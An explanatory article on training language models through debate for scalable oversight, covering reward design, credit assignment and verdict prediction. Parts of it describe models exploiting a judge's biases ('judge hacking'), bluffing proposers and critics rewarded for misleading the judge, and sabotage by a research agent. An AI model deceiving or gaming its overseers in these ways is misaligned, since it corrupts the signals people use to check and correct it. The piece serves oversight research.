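# Training AI debaters to win, and when a debater should check the judge's view

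## What debate training is and what it is for

Debate training trains AI systems by rewarding them for winning arguments. Two copies of a language model argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that it wins more often. The judge can be a person or another model, and it usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for supervising systems whose work people cannot check directly. The language models of 2018 were too weak to try it on (Quanta Magazine, *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*), and the main training results date from 2026.

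### The problem: rewarding answers that the rater cannot check

Language models get much of their behavior from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward whatever was rewarded more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people who rate the model's answers. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

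Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael give everyday examples of work that is hard to check. Confirming a graduate-level physics solution takes expertise, checking a literature review takes time, and finding a race condition in code (a bug that depends on the order in which operations run) takes careful reasoning. Researchers call the general problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

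Random mistakes by the rater would slow learning, but systematic ones are worse because training rewards the model for exploiting them. If a rater tends to trust confident prose, the model learns to write confidently whether or not its answer is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking". Debate is meant to make it harder by giving a second strong model a reason to point it out.

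### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, recommends a move. A novice can't assess the move directly, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first copy for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends. Anyone who knows the rules can then count the score, so the novice learns which side was better without understanding the moves.

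In the debate version, both agents see a question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to raise its own chance of winning. In training, copies of one model take both sides (self-play), so the opponent gets stronger as the model does.

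Their running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer believes it can change the judge's mind and resigns. Nobody has listed every fact about Alaska and Bali. The agents have followed a single line of objections and replies, and if both chose their best move at each step, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out. (An analogy from complexity theory, under idealized assumptions, backs this up.)

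All of this depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, a dishonest answer is likely to lose against a capable opponent, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) used a small experiment to test whether debate favors honesty. A classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and with randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player first declared which digit they would argue for and then took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Honesty had a real advantage, but the players could only select evidence, whereas a liar writing prose can also make it up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*,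 published the same year, questioned whether honesty keeps its advantage outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

### Two formats

Later experiments turned the proposal into two main formats. In the older one, the experimenter assigns each debater one of two candidate answers to a question. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this format with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations matched the text exactly.

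One of these debates is about what a character called Teena does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she goes on a hike with her neighbor Eddie. Debater A must argue that they go prospecting, find no radioactivity and have lunch. Debater B must argue that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

- In the first round, A quotes Eddie's hope of finding uranium and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches and go home. B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who has not read the story could easily believe either.
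- In the second, A replies that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B offers more of Eddie's explanation and insists that the hike was also a lesson.
- In the third, A repeats the order of events. B now argues that Teena goes on learning throughout the story and that her role goes beyond one dinner conversation, which more or less gives the point away.

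A has the correct answer. Eddie does explain isotopes in the story, as B's evidence showed, but B was wrong about when he does so, and it took an opponent who had read the text to point that out. Khan and colleagues remark that a single advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

The second format starts from an open question. A proposer writes its own answer, a critic argues against it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which includes a debate from just past the midpoint of training. The problem is to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio.

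The proposer writes y for log₂ x, which turns the three terms into y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. The square of the middle term must equal the product of the outer two, so y² − 4y − 12 = 0. This means y is 6 or −2, and x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer then checks both values of y and finds that 6 gives the terms 6, 4, 8/3, with ratio 2/3, and −2 gives −2, 0, 0, with ratio 0.

The critic declares the answer wrong. It complains that the proposer stated the squaring rule only for a nonzero first term and then applied it to every y, and so never showed that these are the only solutions. This sounds technical and comes to nothing, because the proposer had checked the leftover case separately: x = 1 gives 0, 1, 2/3, which is not geometric. The judge, a smaller model, works through the algebra and rejects the objection. (A sharper critic might have gone after the second solution, since some textbooks do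 not allow a ratio of zero.)

The choice of format matters a good deal for training. Assigned sides make it easy to measure a judge, since the experimenter knows who is right, but they force one debater to defend a falsehood, and training can't improve an answer that the experimenter assigned. Irving and colleagues wanted both agents to choose what they argue for, so that neither is rewarded specifically for fooling the human. In the second format, the proposer has that freedom, but whether the critic does depends on the rules. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic only to the extent that the judge rejects the answer, so a critic facing a correct solution can gain only by misleading the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win.

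### Training with debate and merely running debates

Researchers can stage a debate with a finished model, without any further training. They prompt two copies of the model to debate, show the transcript to a judge and use the verdict. Khan and colleagues worked this way. They made their debaters more persuasive without changing the model's weights, by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a scoring model rated highest, a technique called best-of-N. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judged debate, with or without training, from a third method also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and vote, with no judge.

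Debate training uses each of the judge's verdicts to update the model's weights. Irving and colleagues note that the debate is needed only during training, so the model can answer directly once it is in use.

Julian Michael, one of the researchers behind the 2024 self-play work, says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that most experiments have shown that debate can make the supervisor more accurate, while the goal is to make the trained model more accurate. A more accurate supervisor does not automatically produce a more accurate model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and Pfau, 2025) depends on debate improving the trained model. It outlines an argument that an AI research agent inside an AI company would not sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. Two of the argument's four main claims are that the agent has become good at the debate game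 and that being good at the game implies being mostly honest. Experiments with untrained debaters are only weak evidence about the second claim, because training has not yet pushed those models to look for the judge's weak spots.

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with methods that leave the opponent out:

- **Consultancy.** One model argues to the judge alone. In the original version the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and Arnesen and colleagues describe this as a worst-case form of RLHF. Elasky and colleagues object that forced false advocacy makes the comparison too easy for debate, and they use "open" consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.
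- **RLAIF**, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model takes the place of the human rater and its judgment supplies the reward. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues this amounts to the proposer and the judge with the critic removed.
- **RLVR**, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the answer with a known correct one. This needs an answer key, and anyone who had the key would not need a judge, so in debate research RLVR serves as an approximate upper limit on how well judge-based training could do.

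### Three measures that can come apart

Success in debate training can mean at least three things. Training increases the win rate, which is the share of debates that a player wins. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Proposal accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. The table uses invented numbers for 100 questions in the proposer-critic format to show how these measures can differ.

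| Situation | Correct answers (proposal accuracy) | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| Proposer gets better at the problems | 75 | 64 | 6 | 70% | 83% |
| Proposer learns to bluff | 55 | 52 | 38 | 90% | 59% |
| Proposer improves, critic learns to bluff | 75 | 30 | 5 | 35% | 50% |

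The proposer wins whenever the judge accepts its answer, right or wrong. The judge is accurate when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Someone watching only the win rate would rank the third row best, although it has the fewest correct answers. In the last row the judge does no better than chance, but the proposer solves as many problems as in the second. That matters if the developer plans to discard the critic and keep the answers. Kenton and colleagues saw the proposer produce the third row's pattern in training without a critic, and they describe a critic producing the last row's pattern in concurrent work by another group.

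When debaters are assigned sides, there is no proposal accuracy to measure. If a model debates its own copy and the two swap sides on every question, its average win rate is always 50%, however accurate the judge is. Arnesen and colleagues therefore measure win rate against versions of the model saved at other points in training, and measure judge accuracy separately on debates between identical copies.

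The reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the truth affects it only through the judge. This raises the question of what a model learns when it is rewarded only for winning. A second question is when a debater gains by finding out early what the judge thinks. In the vacation example, an agent resigns once it thinks the judge's mind is made up, which requires some estimate of what the judge currently believes. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, the debaters never learn the judge's prior opinion. Khan and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge asks questions between rounds, and those questions may reveal a doubt.

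## How the judge's verdict becomes a training signal

After a debate, the trainer converts the judge's verdict into a number for each debater, then applies a rule that turns this number into a small change in how likely the model is to write the same words again. Researchers have handled both steps in several ways, and the choice affects which arguments a debater learns to make.

### From a verdict to a number

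The simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This loses information because a debater who raises the judge's confidence in their answer from 10% to 45% gets the same zero as one who leaves it at 2%. A reward based on the judge's confidence keeps that information. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an early version from work at New York University and Anthropic. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B gets a small negative one.

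When Arnesen and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to state probabilities, the numbers were overconfident. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name when writing out the winner, instead of using the probabilities it stated.

Kenton and colleagues run the judge eight times on the same transcript and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single vote from the same judge would give the same reward on average, but with a standard deviation of about 0.43 instead of 0.15. They also apply penalties that don't depend on the verdict. A critique or rebuttal that exceeds its word limit loses an amount proportional to the excess, and a response with badly formatted hidden reasoning gets −1 instead of its usual reward.

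Arnesen and colleagues tried two further forms of the reward, the logarithm of the judge's confidence p and its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The choice of form can change which argument earns a debater more reward. Suppose argument X always leaves the judge's confidence in the debater's side at 0.55, while argument Y leaves it at 0.98 half the time and at 0.15 the other half, for a mean of 0.565.

| Reward | Average for X | Average for Y | Better choice |
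|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss (a win is anything above 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.50 | X |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.565 | Y |
| Logarithm of confidence | −0.60 | −0.96 | X |
| Logit of confidence | 0.20 | 1.08 | Y |

If the reward depends only on winning or losing, a narrow win earns as much as a crushing one, so X gets a perfect score. The logarithm is steepest at low values, so falling from 0.55 to 0.15 lowers the reward by 1.30, while rising from 0.55 to 0.98 raises it by only 0.58. The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the reward slightly more than going from 0.50 to 0.90.

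Whether the share of repeated votes favors X or Y depends on how the judge votes. If a judge with 0.55 confidence in the debater votes for the debater 55% of the time, the average share equals the confidence, and Y is better. If the judge always votes for the side that seems more likely, all eight votes agree, so the share is always 1 or 0, and X is better.

The logarithm has another drawback in a two-player game. Confidence rewards of p and 1 − p always sum to 1, but log p and log(1 − p) sum to −1.39 when the judge is at 0.5 and −2.41 when the judge is at 0.9, so the players have some common interest in leaving the judge undecided.

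It isn't obvious which argument a developer should want. If X is a vague case that never quite convinces or fails, and Y is a specific claim that the judge can check but sometimes misreads, rewarding confidence would encourage the more informative debater. But Y could just as well be a bluff that the opponent exposes half the time.

### A loss that uses the size of the reward

Arnesen and colleagues based their training on direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Each of their pairs consists of two speeches for the same side at the same point in the same debate, so a speech isn't marked as better merely because its side was easier to defend.

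The pairs come from letting one debater write two alternative speeches at each of its turns. A debate has two turns, so this produces a tree with four versions of the debate, and the judge scores the end of each one. A second-turn speech gets the judge's confidence at its own ending, and a first-turn speech gets the average over the two endings that follow from it. For example, if one opening leads to 0.70 and 0.50 and the other to 0.60 and 0.40, the openings score 0.60 and 0.50. Each tree contains three pairs, one from the first turn and two from the second. Trees for both sides of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

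For one pair of speeches, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

L = H(P, P_θ) − α π_θ(y_w | x)

with

P = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β [log(π_θ(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x)) − log(π_θ(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x))])

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt, which includes the question, the story, the assigned side and the debate so far. y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, and y_w is whichever of them has the higher reward.
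- r is a speech's reward, here the judge's average confidence at the endings that follow from it.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. P is therefore the target, meaning how strongly the model ought to prefer y₀ to y₁.
- γ sets how strong a preference a given difference in reward implies. The value was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy.
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. P_θ is the preference that the model has acquired relative to that copy.
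- β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. A larger value keeps it closer.
- H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- α, set to 0.005, adds a slight push toward the better speech.

(The paper prints the last term with a plus sign. Minimizing the loss would then make the better speech less likely, which is the opposite of what the text describes, so the formula above has a minus.)

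Suppose the two speeches score 0.80 and 0.60. The target P is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Without the small α term, the loss is lowest when the expression inside P_θ also equals 1.4. Since β is 0.5, the difference between the two log ratios must be 2.8, so training has multiplied the odds of the first speech against the second by e^2.8, or about 16. If the speeches score 0.62 and 0.60, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.3. Standard DPO marks the first speech as better in both pairs and pushes equally toward complete preference, which amounts to setting γ to infinity.

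To compare the reward forms, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model with each for one round, scaling γ so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight. They then had the models debate each other. The table gives the win rates of the two alternatives to plain confidence.

| Reward form | Against the starting model | Against standard DPO | Against the confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
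| Logit | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Logarithm | 79% | 67% | 41% |

All three forms that use the size of the reward beat standard DPO by a wide margin. Plain confidence beat the other two by a smaller margin, and that result comes from a single round of training with one judge. The logit did worse than plain confidence even though it arguably had the best theoretical case, since with γ = 1, P becomes the probability that y₀ wins and y₁ loses, given that exactly one of them wins. The scoring method may have helped confidence a little, because in the paper's tournaments the two models debate each question twice, swapping sides, and the one with the higher average confidence wins. The tournaments also measure wins before the judge, so they don't show which reward form makes debaters more truthful.

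### Policy gradients with one model on both sides

The DPO recipe collects a large set of debates and then trains on it. The main 2026 experiments instead use policy gradients, in which the model debates, collects its rewards, updates and debates again, so that it always learns from its own current behavior. In the basic form of the method, the change in the weights θ after a player writes text y in situation s is proportional to

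(R − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | s)

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the text more likely. R is the player's reward and b is a baseline, usually an average of past or parallel rewards. The update makes text more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

In a debate, the two roles need separate baselines. Suppose proposers score 0.70 on average and critics 0.30, and that in one debate the proposer scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Subtracting a common average of 0.50 gives +0.25 for the proposer's text and −0.25 for the critic's, though most of this comes from the roles and little from what either player wrote. Subtracting each role's own average gives +0.05 and −0.05. The common baseline adds a lot of noise to each update, although its constant error cancels over many samples.

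A common solution is to run several debates on the same problem, average the rewards separately for proposers and critics, and compare each player's reward with the average for its role. This also corrects for the problem's difficulty, because a proposer that gets 0.40 when others get 0.20 has done well. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a running average for each role in a related setting, where a model played tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself and the rules decided who won. Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left its thinking sections empty.

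Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for both players, and a prompt assigns the role. Each reward applies only to the text that its own player wrote, so the updates don't cancel even though the two rewards always add up to 1. When the critic does unusually well, training makes that critique more likely as a reply to that solution and makes the solution less likely as an answer to the problem.

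The two roles can still interfere with each other because they share weights, but giving each role its own weights would double the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable. Only about half of each batch trains the proposer to write solutions, so debate takes longer to reach its peak accuracy.

They also train only one turn of each debate at a time. In a debate that consists of a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, the procedure is:

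1. Pick one of the three turns at random, say the critique.
2. Let the model write the turns before it once. This produces a single solution, the shared prefix.
3. Sample several critiques of that solution.
4. Continue each version to the end, with one rebuttal each, and collect the judge's votes.
5. Update the model on the critiques only.

If four critiques win 2, 4, 1 and 3 out of eight votes each, their rewards are 0.25, 0.50, 0.125 and 0.375, with a mean of about 0.31. If the algorithm subtracts this mean, the second critique gets about +0.19 and the third about −0.19. None of the four had the advantage of facing a worse solution than the others. Chance still affects the rewards through the rebuttals and the votes, because each critique gets only one continuation.

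The trees that Arnesen and colleagues used serve the same purpose, but they branch at every turn the chosen debater takes, which doubles the number of endings each time. This takes little compute in a two-turn debate but a lot in a long one. Branching at a single random turn keeps the number of endings fixed.

### Which turn earned the reward

Branching measures a turn's value by trying alternatives to it. Another approach measures the judge's belief after every turn and rewards the turn according to how that belief changed. Arnesen et al. and Kenton et al. both base their rewards on the final verdict instead. The evidence on per-turn rewards comes from related tasks such as persuasion and web search.

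Write p₀ for the judge's belief before the first turn and p_T for the belief after the last. If the player receives every change in belief, the payments add up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_(T−1)) = p_T − p₀

The beliefs in between cancel in the total, leaving the final belief minus p₀. The player can't influence p₀, so the plan with the highest total also gives the highest final belief. A player who plans the whole debate will therefore argue exactly as before, and gains nothing from extra turns that don't change the judge's belief.

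Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer can add a reward at each step equal to the change in any function of the situation without changing which policy is best. Any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in training rewards to such additions.

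In debate, the judge's final belief varies from one debate to the next, so the per-turn rewards add up to an extra reward for final belief. This is harmless if the final reward is already the judge's confidence, but if the final reward is for a win or a loss, the per-turn rewards add a second goal. The effect can be small. In the example of X and Y, the belief rewards would need more than 33 times the weight of the win before Y became the better choice.

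In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade a simulated listener, who could accept a proposal, accept it on a condition, reject it or stay undecided. After each exchange, they copied the conversation and asked the listener in the copy three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They recorded the probabilities of yes and no, then discarded the copy. The persuader never saw the answers, but its reward included the change in them.

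The weight on these belief rewards strongly affected the results. After the same amount of training, the listener fully accepted in 21.7% of test conversations with a weight of 0, in 52.5% with a weight of 0.5, and in 25.0% with a weight of 1. Without belief rewards, all the attempts at a scenario often ended the same way, so none differed from the group average and the model had nothing to learn from. At its best, the model trained with a weight of 1 made the listener as receptive as the most successful model did, but it won full acceptance much less often. These are single training runs, so the exact percentages may not mean much, but the explanation for the decline at high weight fits the theory. The model was learning to raise the listener's belief, which was not quite the same as winning full acceptance.

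The cancellation argument also assumes a player who looks ahead to the end. Consider two ways of arguing a case over two turns:

| Path | Start | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.10, +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Dip first | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.05, +0.35 | +0.30 |

In the second path, a proposer might admit that a step in its proof has a gap and then fill it. A learner that counts the whole debate prefers this path. A learner that credits each turn only with its immediate effect compares +0.10 with −0.05 and takes the steady path, so it never reaches the second turn of the better one. This is especially worrying for debate, since conceding a point often hurts the debater right away and helps only later, if at all.

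Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained a persuader in this one-turn-ahead way. They found it hard to train over whole conversations, so they split conversations into single turns and rewarded each turn for the immediate shift in the listener's agreement, as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. On the first turn above, this gives +0.20 for the steady path and −0.10 for the dip. The method still improved persuasion. Over three turns by each speaker, a small model raised agreement by an average of 11.8 points before training and 14.6 after, or 17.5 when it also received predictions of the listener's objections and attitudes. However, no rival persuader competed for the listener, so the experiment gives little evidence of how such a learner would fare against a good critic.

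A compromise is to also credit a turn with what happens over the next few turns. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search for information and measured progress by the probability a frozen model assigned to the correct answer, given what the agent had collected so far. A search may return only a list of links, with the probability jumping later, when the agent opens one of them. The method therefore credits each action with a discounted average of the changes over several steps. Applied to the two paths with no discount, a two-turn average gives the first turn 0.075 on the steady path and 0.15 on the other, which restores the right order. However, the credits no longer add up exactly to the difference between end and start. *TRACE* also relied on knowing the correct answer during training. A debate trainer would have to use the judge's belief instead, and that belief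 can be wrong.

Clipping the rewards, by setting negative ones to zero, breaks the sum in a way that is easier to exploit. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions and rewarded each question by the change in the log probability the model gave to the secret word. They clipped negative changes so that a temporary loss of confidence would not be penalized. The larger of their two models succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% when only the outcome was rewarded. Clipping would be risky in a debate, because each time the judge's belief fell from 0.50 to 0.40 and recovered, the debater would gain log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22, even though the belief had not changed overall.

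Another option is to keep the final reward unchanged and only divide it differently among the turns. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) does this for agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. An estimate updated after every turn scales each turn's share of the credit up or down within fixed bounds, but never changes its sign. In a debate, a concession by the eventual winner would therefore still earn a positive reward, even if the judge's belief fell at that moment. A good argument in a lost debate would still count against the debater.

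Any per-turn reward scheme for debate must also account for the opponent's turns, which change the judge's belief. Suppose the belief in the proposer's answer starts at 0.50, rises to 0.70 after the solution, drops to 0.40 after the critique and recovers to 0.60 after the rebuttal. If the proposer is rewarded only for the changes on its own turns, it gets 0.20 twice, for a total of 0.40, although the belief has risen by 0.10. Overclaiming would be rewarded twice, first when the judge believes the claim and again when the rebuttal regains some of the belief lost to the critique. Measuring the change from the start of one proposer turn to the start of the next fixes this, because the solution then gets −0.10 and the rebuttal +0.20. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, by giving the rebuttal the same final reward as the solution.

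## How a debater predicts the final verdict

A debater choosing between two arguments, or deciding whether to concede a point, needs to estimate the judge's final verdict. The judge's current belief is a poor guide to the value of a turn that helps only later in the debate.

### The expected verdict

Let h be the transcript so far and τ the complete transcript. The expected verdict for debater A is

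V(h) = E[c(τ) | h, π_A, π_B]

where c(τ) is the judge's final confidence in A's side, and π_A and π_B describe how the two debaters will play from here on. If the verdict is only a win or a loss, c is 1 or 0, and V is A's chance of winning. B's expected verdict is 1 − V.

The judge's current belief can be far from V. In the vacation debate, suppose the judge is 80% in favor of Bali. Alice is about to mention the passport, which will bring that down to 20%. There is an even chance that Bob knows about the expedited service, which would bring it back up to 70%. The expected verdict for Bali is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45. If Alice had never thought of the passport, the expected verdict would still be 0.80.

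A correct forecast can't drift in a predictable direction. If a debater expects to put its chances of winning at 0.80 after its next speech, it should put them at 0.80 now. The judge's belief can drift predictably, since anyone who knew what Alice was about to say could predict that it would fall.

Because V depends on both players, it changes as they train. Kenton and colleagues played saved versions of their proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic kept improving against a fixed proposer for about the first quarter, so a forecast fitted to the early debaters would have gone out of date.

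### Playing the debate to its end

The most direct way for a debater to estimate the final verdict is a rollout. It copies the debate at the current point, has models play both sides to the end, and records the judge's confidence. It then repeats this and averages the results.

One rollout per speech can be enough for training, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because the errors average out over thousands of speeches. A debater choosing a speech in the middle of a debate needs many more rollouts. Suppose the final verdicts after each of two speeches have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one speech is better by 0.05 on average. The debater needs 128 rollouts per speech for that difference to be twice its standard error.

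This was practical in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment because each ending needed only a few pixels and a call to a small classifier. Their players ran 10,000 rollouts per move with Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more rollouts to lines of play that look promising. Noise still affected the results. The liar counted as winning if any of the nine wrong digits worked, so it benefited from any search that went its way by luck. When the researchers averaged three games for each lie, the honest player's win rate with six pixels rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. Noise has the same effect on any player that picks the highest of several noisy estimates, since the highest one is usually too high.

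Rollouts also require a good imitation of the opponent and a judge that can evaluate many endings. Self-play provides the imitation, at least in training, but a human judge is not going to read 128 endings.

### A model of the judge

Irving and colleagues proposed training a model on people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. This model could be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can check the model by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates. A debater could use such a model to predict the final verdict, applying it either at the end of a rollout or directly to an unfinished transcript.

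The judge that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned is a model of this kind. It learned from human verdicts on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, and roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. For some of the consultancies, it learned to predict the verdict given after the third round of speeches from the first round alone. This was forecasting in the strict sense, although the researchers did it to cover more questions. They expected it might make the judge less well calibrated, but the finished judge's calibration was close to ideal.

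A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, it was overconfident and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though consultants were right only half the time.

An overconfident judge can make the training signal too weak or too strong. With the paper's loss and γ = 7, confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target preference of 0.80 for the better speech. If the judge instead reports 0.99 and 0.97 for the same two speeches, the target is only 0.53, which barely favors the better speech. Confidences of 0.55 and 0.45 should give a mild preference of 0.67, but a judge that exaggerates them to 0.95 and 0.05 gives a preference of nearly 1.

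A debater can be calibrated about the verdict without being calibrated about the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested 297 human judges on debates that used a cognitive bias to favor one side. The 86 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. Each additional point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the favored side, though this trend was only just statistically significant. A model could predict these judges perfectly and still be a bad guide to the correct answer, but this doesn't matter for a debater whose only goal is to win.

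A judge model is also least reliable on the kinds of argument missing from its training data. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their small model, they tested it as a consultant. Their judge sided with it only 36% of the time, even though it was right in half the cases. The judge had been trained on speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and they suspect it reacted to speeches that were weaker or simply unfamiliar. Its comparisons between debaters were more reliable. The win rates it gave to different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with those from an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

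Instead of fine-tuning a model, one can give it a description of the judge. Carro and colleagues assign a model judge a prior belief and tell it to rely only on that belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge. This makes the starting view easy to control, but the view may not move as far as a person's would. They found that people correct their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models do not. A debater that rehearsed against such a model might give up on arguments that would have persuaded a person.

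### Searching a tree from its leaves

Averaging over rollouts treats the opponent's reply as a random draw, but a good opponent looks for the most damaging reply. To account for this, the debater can lay out many possible debates as a tree, have the judge score the endings, and work backward from those scores.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each problem, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct, and the probability of yes, as a share of the two, is the score. Without rebuttals, the calculation runs as follows:

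1. For each solution, rank the critiques by how far they lower the score.
2. Give the more damaging critiques more weight, and take the weighted average of the scores. This is the solution's expected verdict.
3. Rank the solutions by their expected verdicts, and give the higher ones more weight.

The weights come from best-of-n sampling. Draw n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keep the best. If rank N is the best item and rank 1 the worst, the chance of keeping the item of rank r is

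(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower. Subtracting the chance that every draw falls below r leaves the chance that r is the highest rank drawn. With four items and two draws, the chances from worst to best are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. With 50 items and ten draws, the best item has an 18% chance, the next best 15%, and the item of rank 25 about 0.03%. Since n appears only in the formula, the researchers can change it to strengthen or weaken either player without generating new text.

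A small tree shows why the critic matters. When the judge sees only the solutions, it scores a wrong answer 0.85 and a right one 0.75. Each answer then receives one of two possible critiques. The wrong answer's final score is 0.90 if the critique misses the error and 0.30 if it finds it. The right answer's final score is 0.80 or 0.70, depending on the critique.

| Critic | Wrong answer | Right answer | Proposer prefers |
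|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.75 | Wrong |
| Average (either critique equally likely) | 0.60 | 0.75 | Right |
| Best of two draws | 0.45 | 0.725 | Right |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |

The third row uses the formula with N = 2 and n = 2, so the more damaging critique has a weight of 3/4. Even an average critic changes the proposer's choice, and a stronger one widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.40. Estimating the second row from one random critique per answer would be risky, because half the time the wrong answer would get the harmless critique and look better. Arcadia Alignment points out that Khan and colleagues filled the opponent's turn with a placeholder when they scored arguments, which takes less compute but comes close to the first row.

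Predicting the verdict from the most damaging critique can be less accurate than averaging over several critiques. Suppose nine out of ten critiques leave the right answer's score at 0.75, and the tenth is a bluff that lowers it to 0.20. The right answer's average is 0.695, which beats the wrong answer's average of 0.60. But if each answer is judged by its lowest score, the right answer loses, 0.20 to 0.30. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post found that most of the benefit of extra critiques and rebuttals came from averaging over them. Choosing the most damaging ones added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round.

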